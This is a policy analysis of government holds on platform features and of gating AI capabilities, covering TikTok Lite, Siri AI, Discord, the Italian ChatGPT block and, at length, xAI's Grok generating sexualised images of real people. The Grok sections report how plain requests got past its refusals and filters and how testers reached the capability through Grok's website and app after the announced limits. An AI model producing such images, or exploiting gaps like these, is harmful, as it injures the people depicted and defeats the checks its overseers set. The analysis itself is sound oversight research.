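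In July TikTok offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, without admitting a breach. It also promised not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case, so breaking either would violate the DSA and could lead to a fine. This was the first DSA case the Commission closed, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

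The Commission concluded that no extra safeguard could remove the risk, because the rewards themselves encouraged compulsive use. It also considered a permanent withdrawal proportionate, partly because TikTok had offered no milder measure that would have addressed the concerns equally well. That argument is weak, since TikTok may have decided that a trial in two countries wasn't worth a long dispute. No court examined whether the rewards were as harmful as the Commission feared, and the programme ran too briefly to provide much evidence.

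TikTok's promise not to get around the ban prevents it from bringing the programme back under a new name. The Commission expects this to be easy to monitor, because it considers any feature that directly rewards regular or longer use likely to have a critical impact, and TikTok would have to assess such a feature before launch and send the Commission a report. TikTok could still misjudge a new feature, but it can no longer claim not to know how the Commission views such rewards.

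### Apple's new Siri and the blame for its absence

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and announced that it would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Europeans would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Apple Watch would not get it either, because the watch relies on the iPhone. No authority had ordered this geographic withholding.

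Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said the Commission interpreted the law so strictly that Apple would have had to give any company's assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It also said that it had designed a safer solution and a plan to introduce it over 18 months, but that the Commission had rejected its proposals. According to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026), one of these proposals was what Apple called a Trusted System Agent.

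Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no rival assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Regnier also confirmed that the two sides had been in contact, but said Apple had failed to develop a way for other assistants to work with the iPhone that met EU privacy and security standards.

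The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Regnier was right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI. But Apple could face a heavy fine if it launched the assistant and denied rivals the same access, so the law did prevent Apple from launching on the terms it wanted. The 18-month rollout plan and the 18-month exemption may be the same proposal described differently. The question is whether rivals would have had to wait while Apple's own assistant was already available.

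### Telling a required delay from pressure

A published order, or a rule that plainly forbids the launch, would show that the law required a delay. Without one, it helps to check whether the company withheld the feature only where the law applies. The Commission has placed the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA's strictest duties, but not those of the Mac or the Vision Pro. Apple withheld the feature in the EU only on the iPhone and iPad. This supports its claim that the DMA was the reason, since it could have withheld the feature on the Mac too if it had only wanted to inconvenience as many European customers as possible.

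Later events also help to test a company's explanation for a hold. Apple kept its first set of AI features off European iPhones in 2024, citing the DMA, and released them there in spring 2025. In September 2025 it held back live translation on its AirPods headphones in the EU, then released it that December. The DMA remained in force throughout, so it had not made either launch impossible. Apple may have needed the time for engineering work, in which case the law did delay the launches. The launch of Meta AI fits Meta's explanation less well, because the company eventually released it without the European data it had described as necessary.

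A company's publicity is weaker evidence. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than Apple's unusually sharp press release, and reported that critics saw it as a deliberate attempt to put pressure on the EU. Apple named the law in the headline, on the day it presented the product. This shows that Apple wanted customers to blame the EU, but a company can campaign against a law that really does obstruct it. Withholding a major feature also hurts Apple by making new iPhones less attractive in a large market.

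On this evidence, the DMA probably ruled out the launch Apple wanted, and Apple then used the delay to campaign against the law. Whether Apple could have launched lawfully in 2026 depends on the details of its plan. If the plan gave rivals working access from the first day and only improved it over the 18 months, the Commission was inflexible. If it gave rivals nothing at first, "exemption" was a fair description of it. Apple or the Commission could largely settle this by publishing the proposal, without its trade secrets, and the Commission's reasons for rejecting it.

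## Judging whether a hold worked

A company's compliance doesn't show that a hold worked. Almost every company in the cases so far stopped or waited when an authority objected, but a company can obey an order completely while the people causing harm move to another app. A hold that protects some users may also do more harm to others than it prevents. It helps to ask separately whether the company complied, whether the feature changed, whether the hold averted any harm, and what people lost because of the delay.

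### What would count as evidence

Compliance is the easiest to establish, through local tests and server records. A public notice from the company is weaker evidence, but it gives testers specific claims to check. For example, Discord (2026) told Brazilians that it had disabled video in private messages, group messages, voice channels and "Stage" channels, where a few speakers address an audience. A tester can try video in each of the four.

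Users may get around a hold that the company obeys. Just after Discord switched off video, sign-ups from Brazil for Proton VPN's free app rose by 800%, according to TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage spikes in Brazil amid Discord feature block*. A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be in another country. The figure comes from a manager at Proton, which sells the VPN, and has no starting number, so it could mean thousands of people or hundreds of thousands. It also doesn't prove that Discord's video worked for the people who signed up. But groups that use live video for abuse have a stronger reason than most people to install a VPN, so it could matter even if only a few users get around the hold.

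Comparing the version of a feature that a company planned with the version it released shows whether the feature changed. Comparing what happened in other countries then helps show whether the hold caused the change. Discord introduced age checks worldwide in September, a month after Brazil suspended Discord's video. Brazil may have hastened the checks, but PPC Land recounts that Texas, Nevada and Indiana had all taken legal action against Discord in May, so the company had other reasons to check ages.

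Harm is much harder to judge, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the hold. For a hold before launch, they need figures from countries that already have the feature. They also need to count harm on rival services, since crimes may move from Discord to Telegram rather than stop. On the day of the Discord order, Jornal de Brasília reported that experts expected the suspension to hinder crimes but not solve the problem. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

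The harm from a delay includes the benefits users miss, the income businesses lose and the features developers decide not to build. Companies can measure some of this from earlier use or from use abroad, but they have an interest in making the total look large. Discord's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy asked Brazilians to describe how they run businesses on the platform, Macia reported. Such replies can prove that the suspension hurt some people, but people it barely affected are unlikely to write in. The harm from holding back WhatsApp usernames is easier to overlook, since nobody pays separately to keep a phone number private.

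### The cases side by side

The table measures the time to intervention from the announcement or launch, or back from the planned launch if the authority acted before it. It measures the length of the delay from the order, the switch-off or the planned launch, depending on the case, so small differences mean little.

| Case | Instrument | Time to intervention | Legal power | Length of delay | Company response | Change to the feature |
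|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp usernames, India, 2026 | Pre-launch hold | 2 days after announcement | Disputed | 157 days by 5 December, apparently continuing | Promised to wait | Unknown |
| Discord live video, Brazil, 2026 | Post-launch suspension | About 7 years after launch | Child protection and administrative procedure laws | 108 days, then partly lifted | Complied but contested the order | Only for adults with a confirmed age |
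| WhatsApp payments, Brazil, 2020 | Post-launch suspension | 8 days after launch | Payments law | 280 days until partial approval | Obtained authorisation | Authorised subsidiary; otherwise unknown |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Post-launch suspension of a data practice | 6 days after the policy took effect | Data protection law | 59 days | Accepted a compliance plan | Notices, simpler objection form, no minors' data |
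| TikTok feed without registration, Brazil, 2024 | Post-launch suspension | Unknown | Data protection law | None during the appeal; unknown afterwards | Appealed | Unknown |
| WhatsApp Communities, Brazil, 2022 | Delay chosen by the company | No order | None | About 12 weeks | Waited until after the election | None known |
| Naver's AI Tab, South Korea, 2026 | Prior review | Company applied | Privacy law | Unknown | Accepted conditions | Opt-out, notices, limits on sensitive data |
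| Meta's celebrity face matching, South Korea, 2025 | Prior review | Company applied | Privacy law | Unknown | Accepted conditions | One comparison per face, then deletion |
| DeepSeek's whole app, South Korea, 2025 | Recommended pause in downloads | About a month after launch | Privacy law; no order | 72 days | Stopped new downloads | Korean privacy policy, training opt-out, age check |
| Facebook Dating, EU, 2020 | Delay chosen under regulatory pressure | 3 days before planned launch | Data protection law; no order | About 8 months | Postponed | Unknown |
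| Google Bard, EU, 2023 | Delay chosen under regulatory pressure | In the week of the planned launch | Data protection law; no order | About 4 weeks | Postponed | More information and user controls |
| Meta's AI training, EU, 2024–25 | Delay chosen under regulatory pressure | 12 days before planned start | Data protection law; no order | 335 days | Paused and revised its plan | Notices, objection form, data filters |
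| TikTok Lite rewards, EU, 2024 | Threatened suspension, then binding promises | Within 3 weeks of launch | Digital Services Act | Permanent | Suspended, then withdrew | Withdrawn |
| Siri AI on iPhones, EU, 2026 | Geographic withholding | No order | Apple blames the Digital Markets Act | No end date | Withheld it | Unknown |

No company in the table openly defied an authority, although TikTok did not have to comply at once in Brazil because it appealed. Authorities tended to act just before a launch or within weeks after it. Discord is the main exception, but the agency acted only five days after opening that case.

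The strength of a regulator's legal power doesn't seem to determine how long a delay lasts. Brazil's central bank had clear power over payments, and its suspension lasted 280 days, while Google settled Irish concerns about Bard in four weeks without any order. The work required is a better guide, because a company can write a notice or add a setting in weeks, but getting a subsidiary authorised or bringing Europe's privacy regulators to a common position takes much longer.

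Most of the known changes left the feature's main function alone. Companies explained more, asked users' permission more clearly or let them opt out. Limits on what the feature did or who could use it were rarer. For WhatsApp usernames and Facebook Dating, the authority never published a definite test, and outsiders can't tell whether the company changed anything. The table has no column for harm averted because it is unknown in nearly every case.

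These patterns come from a badly biased sample. The Discord case drew wide attention after Brazil's first lady released a video calling for the platform's suspension, and the data protection agency opened its investigation soon afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Suspends Discord's Livestreams in First Enforcement Test of Child Protection Law*. The public doesn't hear about a company that mentions a planned feature to a regulator, gets an unfavorable response and quietly drops it. Regulators also have little reason to publicize requests that companies ignored, so compliance probably looks more common in the table than it is. The companies in the table are also larger than average. Calculating percentages from these rows would therefore be a mistake.

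### Ways to measure an effect

The simplest way to judge a hold is to compare complaints before and after it. SaferNet recorded 406 complaints about Discord between January and July 2026, the most for those months since its series began in 2017, according to PPC Land. At that rate, Brazilians would have made about 207 complaints during the 108 days without video. If complaints were independent, chance would typically move that total by about 14 (the square root of 207), so a drop of 30 or more would be hard to attribute to chance.

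Complaints aren't independent of one another, since one notorious server can produce dozens. The number of complaints had also just risen by 54% in a year. Millions of people learned from the publicity where to complain, so complaints could have gone up even if abuse went down.

A second country can help to separate the hold from everything else that changed at the time. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

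effect = (change in the country with the intervention) − (change in a similar country without it)

Suppose reports of impersonation rise from 100 to 130 per million users in a country that gets WhatsApp usernames, and from 100 to 110 in a neighbour that doesn't. The estimated effect of usernames is then 30 − 10, or 20 extra reports per million. This assumes that both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, so a new police campaign in one of them would invalidate the comparison.

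WhatsApp's staggered release allows a stronger version of this comparison. Meta has been releasing usernames in waves since 7 July, so researchers could compare fraud in the early countries with fraud in those still waiting, and repeat the comparison as more countries join. If fraud rose after each wave only in the countries that had just received usernames, coincidence would be unlikely. But Meta chooses the order, and it might start with countries where it expects little trouble.

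Comparing accounts within one country would be better still. According to Smartprix, WhatsApp first activated usernames for a very small number of people across the test and ordinary versions of the app. If it picked them at random, Meta could check whether other users reported their accounts for fraud more often than accounts without the feature. The comparison would probably still understate the danger, because fraudsters would seek out the feature once everyone could have it. Only Meta has the data, so a regulator would have to ask for the results.

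Brazil's court-ordered police reports on Discord will provide another kind of evidence. Discord must also keep technical records for inspectors, and Estadão notes that the court's permission does not certify the company's technology. The court's fines apply to crimes committed by or against minors and shown live, according to *Justiça libera lives do Discord no Brasil sob vigilância policial* (Fischer, 2026), so the police reports could yield a count of serious cases. But the police will be looking harder than before and will presumably find more. They could learn about the suspension itself only if they searched the months before and during it just as carefully.

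### The Italian block of ChatGPT

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the effects of holding back a single feature. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked all of ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, explains why Italy's block on ChatGPT suited researchers. The authority acted because of privacy concerns, not economic ones, it gave no warning, and Italians were already using ChatGPT widely. For these reasons, a sudden change in their work would probably have come from the block.

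Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' output. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code and records the time of every action. They found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

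That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of software that others can install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the block reduced that by some 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly, and users without an affiliation showed no effect.

The two economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which they instead found no significant change in output overall. They followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after it. Their margin of error roughly rules out a fall of more than 4% in the share of users doing productive work on a given day.

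Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Experienced users worked about as much as before, though there are signs that they resolved fewer reported problems. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners were slow to notice. The economists also admit that ChatGPT may have distracted people.

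*Beyond Code* (2025), a newer analysis of the block, reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that productivity among the Italian users it studied fell by 8.7% in the first week. It excludes later weeks because Italians may have found ways around the block by then. The studies measure productivity differently, so both could be right. But the effect of even this famous block remains uncertain, and all of the studies describe the ChatGPT of early 2023. Coding tools have improved so much since then that a similar block would probably reduce programmers' productivity far more today.

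The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian searches about VPNs with an estimate of what they would have been without the block. On Google's 100-point scale, searches were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed. *Beyond Code* also found that interest in VPNs rose during the block and returned to normal afterwards.

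A hold on one feature could have quite different effects from those in Italy, where people lost a tool they already used and had to change their habits overnight. People waiting for WhatsApp usernames have no habits to change, so a hold disrupts them less at first, but they miss out on more benefits the longer it lasts. Evidence from four working days in Italy therefore can't be used to estimate the losses from a five-month hold in India.

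The Italian block's scope also makes it a misleading guide to feature holds. It removed everything ChatGPT did, from translation to writing code, whereas a feature hold would leave most of that in place. But programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, so the studies measure the loss of one product when close substitutes were available. A hold could also be much harder to evade if the company uses phone numbers to decide who gets a feature, because a VPN can disguise where a connection comes from but can't change the country code of the number behind a WhatsApp account.

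### The loss of apps after the GDPR

The Italian studies can't measure what is lost when companies never build a product. The best-known evidence on that loss comes from the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to be withdrawn, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

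The law discouraged successful apps as well as worthless ones. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the 47% drop in all new apps, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, an NBER summary of the research. Developers apparently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters many attempts also deters some good ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps and total app use would each fall by about a third in the long run. This estimate depends on an economic model and leaves out the value of privacy, even though the law made apps less intrusive.

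A single hold is unlikely to have a similar effect. The GDPR permanently imposed work on every developer, including hobbyists with no lawyer, whereas most of the holds and delays in the table affected one large company for a limited time. The comparison would be more relevant if holds were common and unpredictable. Small developers might then avoid whole types of feature for fear of a letter they couldn't afford to answer, and no record of the holds would show the features they had avoided building.

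### How failure shows itself

The most visible failure is a hold with no end date. India's hold on WhatsApp usernames still has a purpose if officials are working on common rules for messaging apps. But if they have no questions left for WhatsApp, the hold has become a ban without anyone formally deciding on one.

A feature that returns unchanged can also be a bad sign, though not always. WhatsApp Communities reached Brazil with no known changes, but the worry was about an election that had already passed. A regulator may also examine a feature and find nothing wrong with it. In that case it should publish its reasons, because otherwise the public can't tell whether it found no problem, lost interest or gave in.

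During a hold, users can move to a rival that already offers the feature. Indians who want to hide their phone numbers could use Telegram or Signal throughout the hold on WhatsApp. If new accounts on those apps rose compared with the trend in other countries, that would suggest the hold was moving people to other apps instead of protecting them. The hold might increase their risk if the rival did less to prevent impersonation. Fraud figures for WhatsApp alone would not include fraud on the other apps, so they could make the hold look successful.

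The easiest failure to miss is that nobody checks whether the company complied. After Discord switched off video in Brazil, the data protection agency took 38 days to tell the company that its evidence was insufficient. Until then, anyone who credited the suspension with protecting children was largely relying on Discord's word that video was off.

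## Separating an AI capability from the model behind it

Discord could switch off live video and leave text chat running because its engineers had built the two as separate functions. Some AI capabilities are separate in the same way, but others are mixed in with everything else a model has learned, and a company can only make those harder to use. This difference matters for a capability gate, a rule that forbids a company to offer one AI capability until it meets certain conditions but leaves the model available for other uses.

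The main real-world test came in January 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing people in photos. Such images soon became much rarer on X, its sister social network, but people could still make them on Grok's own website.

### Six places to intervene

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. To remove a capability from the weights, the developer has to leave the relevant material out of the training data or train the model further until it does the task badly. Either method tends to damage related abilities. An image model, for example, learns what bodies look like from the same pictures that let it draw swimmers or illustrate a medical textbook.

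Training a model to refuse does less damage. The developer gives it many examples of requests to decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. But the model still has the ability, so a request that differs enough from the examples may succeed. The developer can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It can change these within minutes, but models don't follow them reliably.

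Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. They can miss forbidden requests and block legitimate ones. Suppose people send an image service 10 million requests a day, and 10,000 of them ask for something forbidden. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 9,500 forbidden requests and 99,900 legitimate ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests will be legitimate, and 500 forbidden ones will still get through. A stricter filter would miss fewer forbidden requests but block more legitimate ones.

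A language model by itself only produces text. To browse the web, run code or pay for something, it needs a tool, a program that carries out its instructions. If a company removes the payment tool, the model can still explain how to buy a train ticket but can't buy one. Removing the tool is less effective if the model also has a browser, as with ChatGPT Wallet, because the browser may give it another way to pay.

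Image editing and voice often run as separate functions, sometimes on a separate model, and each has its own button. These are the AI capabilities most like a platform feature, and the company can switch them off in the same way. But it has to find every route to the function, because the same image editor may serve a social network, a website, a phone app and other companies' software.

Finally, the company can leave a capability intact but limit who can use it. It might offer the capability only to paying customers, to people who have verified their identity, or to users outside a certain country.

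The speeds in the table are rough, and assume that the company already has the necessary switches and filters.

| Layer | Who controls it | How quickly it can change | Can it differ by country? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer publishes them | Weeks to months | Only with a separate version of the model | Hardly; failed attempts don't prove that the ability is gone |
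| Training to refuse | The developer | Days to weeks | Rarely, though standing instructions can | Partly, with many test requests |
| Filters | Usually the company running the service | Hours to days | Yes | Partly; counting false alarms takes company data |
| Tools and permissions | The company running the service, and the tool's owner | Minutes to hours | Yes | Fairly well, especially with the tool owner's records |
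| Separate functions | The company running the service | Minutes to hours | Yes | Well, if the tester knows every route |
| Access | The company running the service | Minutes to hours | Yes | Well, with test accounts of each kind |

A government that wants action within a week, and only in its own country, can realistically ask for changes to the last four layers. These changes are also the easiest to check, but they leave the ability in the model, so any route the company forgets to block still gives access to the whole capability. The second column matters because a demand sent to the wrong company may achieve nothing. A business that rents a model from a developer can't retrain it, and the developer may not control every filter and button in the products that use it.

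### What Grok's image function did

In late 2025, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it in a few plain words to change the person's clothes. X offered image generation and editing for free, with daily limits.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms, collected more than 20,000 of the resulting images. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found that 53% of the images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images, or some 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, though the researchers relied on Google's Gemini model to judge age, and software can't reliably tell 17 from 19. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) cites a much larger figure, at least 23,000 images of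 child sexual abuse across the whole platform.

Grok's model could do this, and simple requests got past whatever refusals and filters were in place, so nobody had to trick it. According to Vergnolle, internal documents put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

### What five authorities demanded

Users already had the function, so none of the official responses was a pre-launch hold. These five authorities asked for better safeguards, blocked Grok entirely or opened an investigation. None ordered X to suspend only Grok's image editing, as Brazil later did with Discord's video.

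| Authority | First formal step | Instrument | What it demanded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January | Letter about a live service | A review of Grok's safeguards, removal of illegal content, and a report within 72 hours | X promised to comply, according to government sources |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 10 January | Block on all of Grok | An explanation from X | Began restoring access, with conditions, around 1 February |
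| Malaysia's communications regulator | 11 January | Block on all of Grok | Safeguards and compliance with Malaysian law | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January, after contacting X on 5 January | Investigation | An explanation, then information that X had to provide by law | Still open in October, with no findings |
| European Commission | 26 January | Investigation | Whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Still undecided in early December |

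India's letter to X, quoted at length in ANI's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*, came closest to addressing the layers. In it, the ministry told X to review how Grok processed prompts, generated output and handled images, along with its "safety guardrails". The ministry specified the result and left the method to the company, which was sensible because officials couldn't know which layer had failed. But the ban it wanted on nudity or sexualised content "in any form" was extremely broad, covering a painting of an invented person as well as a fake photo of a neighbour.

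The letter threatened X with the loss of its safe harbour. In response, X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*. Those measures dealt with existing images and some of the people who had made them, but did not stop other users from requesting more. X also promised stronger safeguards.

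Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the quickest option for a government that can't change the product itself. Malaysia's order followed earlier notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026). Both blocks were broader than the problem, since they also cut people off from Grok's ordinary answers.

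### How xAI narrowed the function

On 9 January xAI restricted access by account, and users on X began seeing a message from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without subscribing.

Verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". xAI's reason was that it could hold paying users accountable. A payment card helps the police identify someone, but that helps the woman in the picture only after the image has been made.

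The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. A paywall reduces the number of images but wouldn't be expected to reduce that share so sharply by itself, so xAI had probably started to filter requests or outputs too. If verified users kept making images at their old rate, the two changes together would have cut the number of these minimal-clothing images by about 95% (0.22 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50 leaves 4.4%). This estimate is rough because some people may have subscribed to keep using the function, and others may have stopped when the press began to write about it.

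Late on 14 January the company announced two further limits. The first stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing for any user, including subscribers. Under the second, X would block the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW.

A block that follows each country's law leaves the company to work out what that law says. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February. On a literal reading, X could therefore have waited three more weeks before blocking their creation there. The wording also covered only the Grok account and "Grok in X", not the website or the app.

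### What testers found afterwards

At least one claim in the announcement, that only subscribers could create images, was wrong from the start. The next morning, Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) found that people without a subscription could still edit pictures with an "Edit image" button on X, and also on Grok's website and app. A free account in California could generate images of people in bikinis. That may not have broken the promise about illegal images.

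The website was the bigger gap. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Those conversations may not represent what most people do with Grok, but they show that the capability was still available. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than X could, and that some images the group found that day appeared to show minors. Grok declined a sexual prompt that Euronews tried on 20 January, but one refusal is weak evidence because the system may allow the next request.

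In a more thorough test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the new limits were introduced. Grok still sometimes sexualised photos of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects didn't consent, according to *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's version of the report, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, noted that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

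Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in a first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. The more useful result is that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, which shows that xAI's safeguards were weaker. Those companies' models can also handle images, so xAI can't easily argue that nobody knows how to make a chatbot decline.

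Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Hosting an image is a different failure from generating one, since a fake made in early January could still be online in June even if the image generation function had since become safe. Clubic also reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, told American investors that legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million, which gives the company a reason to fix the problem even if no regulator orders it to.

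The two governments that had blocked Grok restored access without waiting for independent tests to show that the safeguards worked. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, two days after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's explanation that "X has confirmed" the safeguards were in place. AI Forensics had found explicit images on Grok's website four days earlier.

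Indonesia ended its block after about three weeks, having received a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for incidents. Its ministry said it would keep verifying these measures and could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, which is better than relying on the promise alone. But neither government's announcement mentions a test that Grok had to pass, so the end of the blocks is poor evidence that xAI had fixed the function.

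### Two laws that missed the capability

British law treated the same capability differently depending on where people used it. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography is outside the act. Ofcom (2026) therefore concluded on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could only consider whether the service's ability to produce pornography required xAI to check users' ages.

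In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested what they could reach, using their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X, according to the regulator's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). Ofcom also planned to research content harmful to children by testing how AI models respond through their programming interfaces, which other companies' software uses to connect to them. These tests can show what a model does without a consumer app's buttons and some of its filters.

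In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had found a weakness in how X kept children from seeing pornography, and X fixed it. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) describes that weakness as unrelated to the reports about Grok. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not reached a conclusion about the Grok function that prompted it.

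The EU's duty to report on risky new functions before launch could have caught this one. The Commission had invoked that duty against TikTok Lite's rewards. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's possible failure to submit such a report among the matters under investigation. X had published three annual risk reports by then. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

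Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out of its reports, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission has not yet said whether it agrees. If it does, platforms will find it harder to leave an AI system out of their reports by treating it as a separate product. Otherwise, a company could avoid the reporting duty by putting the riskiest function on a different website.

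### How developers restrict capabilities themselves

Developers sometimes hold back a dangerous capability without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

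Anthropic restricted the whole model because of a worry about one capability, so people outside the project also couldn't use it for essays and spreadsheets, which raised no concern. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to attack software, and that the skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. This makes the skill hard to separate from the model's other abilities, and a programmer who wants to repair a flaw may start with the same request as a criminal who wants to exploit one.

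OpenAI tried a finer division in February with Trusted Access for Cyber. People verify their identity to use its models for more sensitive security work, while everyone else can still use them for ordinary programming. This suits a capability with both good and bad uses better than a ban would, and better than xAI's paywall, since the ability to pay doesn't show what a person intends. But verifying identity doesn't show that either, and OpenAI still needs filters to decide which requests are sensitive.

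An authority could learn from both designs, but developers adopt them voluntarily. The developer decides who gets access and when to widen it, and can change its mind if a competitor releases something similar. Outsiders can test what an unverified account can do, but they generally can't see whom the company has admitted or how many applicants it has turned away.

### Capabilities that nobody announces

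Grok's image editing had a button, so users, journalists and officials could see that X had added a feature. Many capabilities appear without a visible change like this. A developer replaces a model with a better version, perhaps under the same name, and users discover over the following weeks that it can do things its predecessor couldn't. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws also came with a better model rather than as a separate feature, though Anthropic noticed it before release. An official who waits for companies to announce features, as India's ministry could with WhatsApp usernames, may have nothing to respond to.

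A gate could depend on test results instead. The developer would test every new version on the same set of tasks, such as a few hundred requests to undress people in photos, and would have to notify the authority if the model completed more than an agreed share of them. This requirement would apply whether the developer called the change a feature, an update or nothing at all.

This works only for capabilities that people already worry about, and only if the developer tries hard enough to get the model to succeed. Testers can widen the search by letting experts explore each version freely before release, but users will still try millions of things that the experts didn't. The realistic option for unforeseen capabilities is to suspend them quickly after launch, though some people may already have been harmed by then.

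### Harmless functions that combine

An assistant may be able to look up a person's relatives, imitate a voice and place phone calls. Each function has plenty of good uses, so a regulator who examined them separately could reasonably approve all three. But together they could let a fraudster call someone's grandmother in her grandson's voice.

Checking every combination of functions soon becomes impractical. Twenty functions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each update could change the result for any of them. Even Grok's case involved a combination of image editing and public posting. The editing did much of its damage on X because Grok could post the results where the victim and the victim's friends might see them.

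The best reply is to control the last step, where the harm reaches someone. An agent can prepare a fraudulent payment in many ways, but it needs a payment tool or checkout page to complete the payment. The company can require a person to approve that step, whatever the agent did earlier. While it repaired the filters, X could likewise have stopped Grok from publicly posting altered photos of people. That would have ended the mass public posting at once, though users could still have made images privately and shared them by hand.

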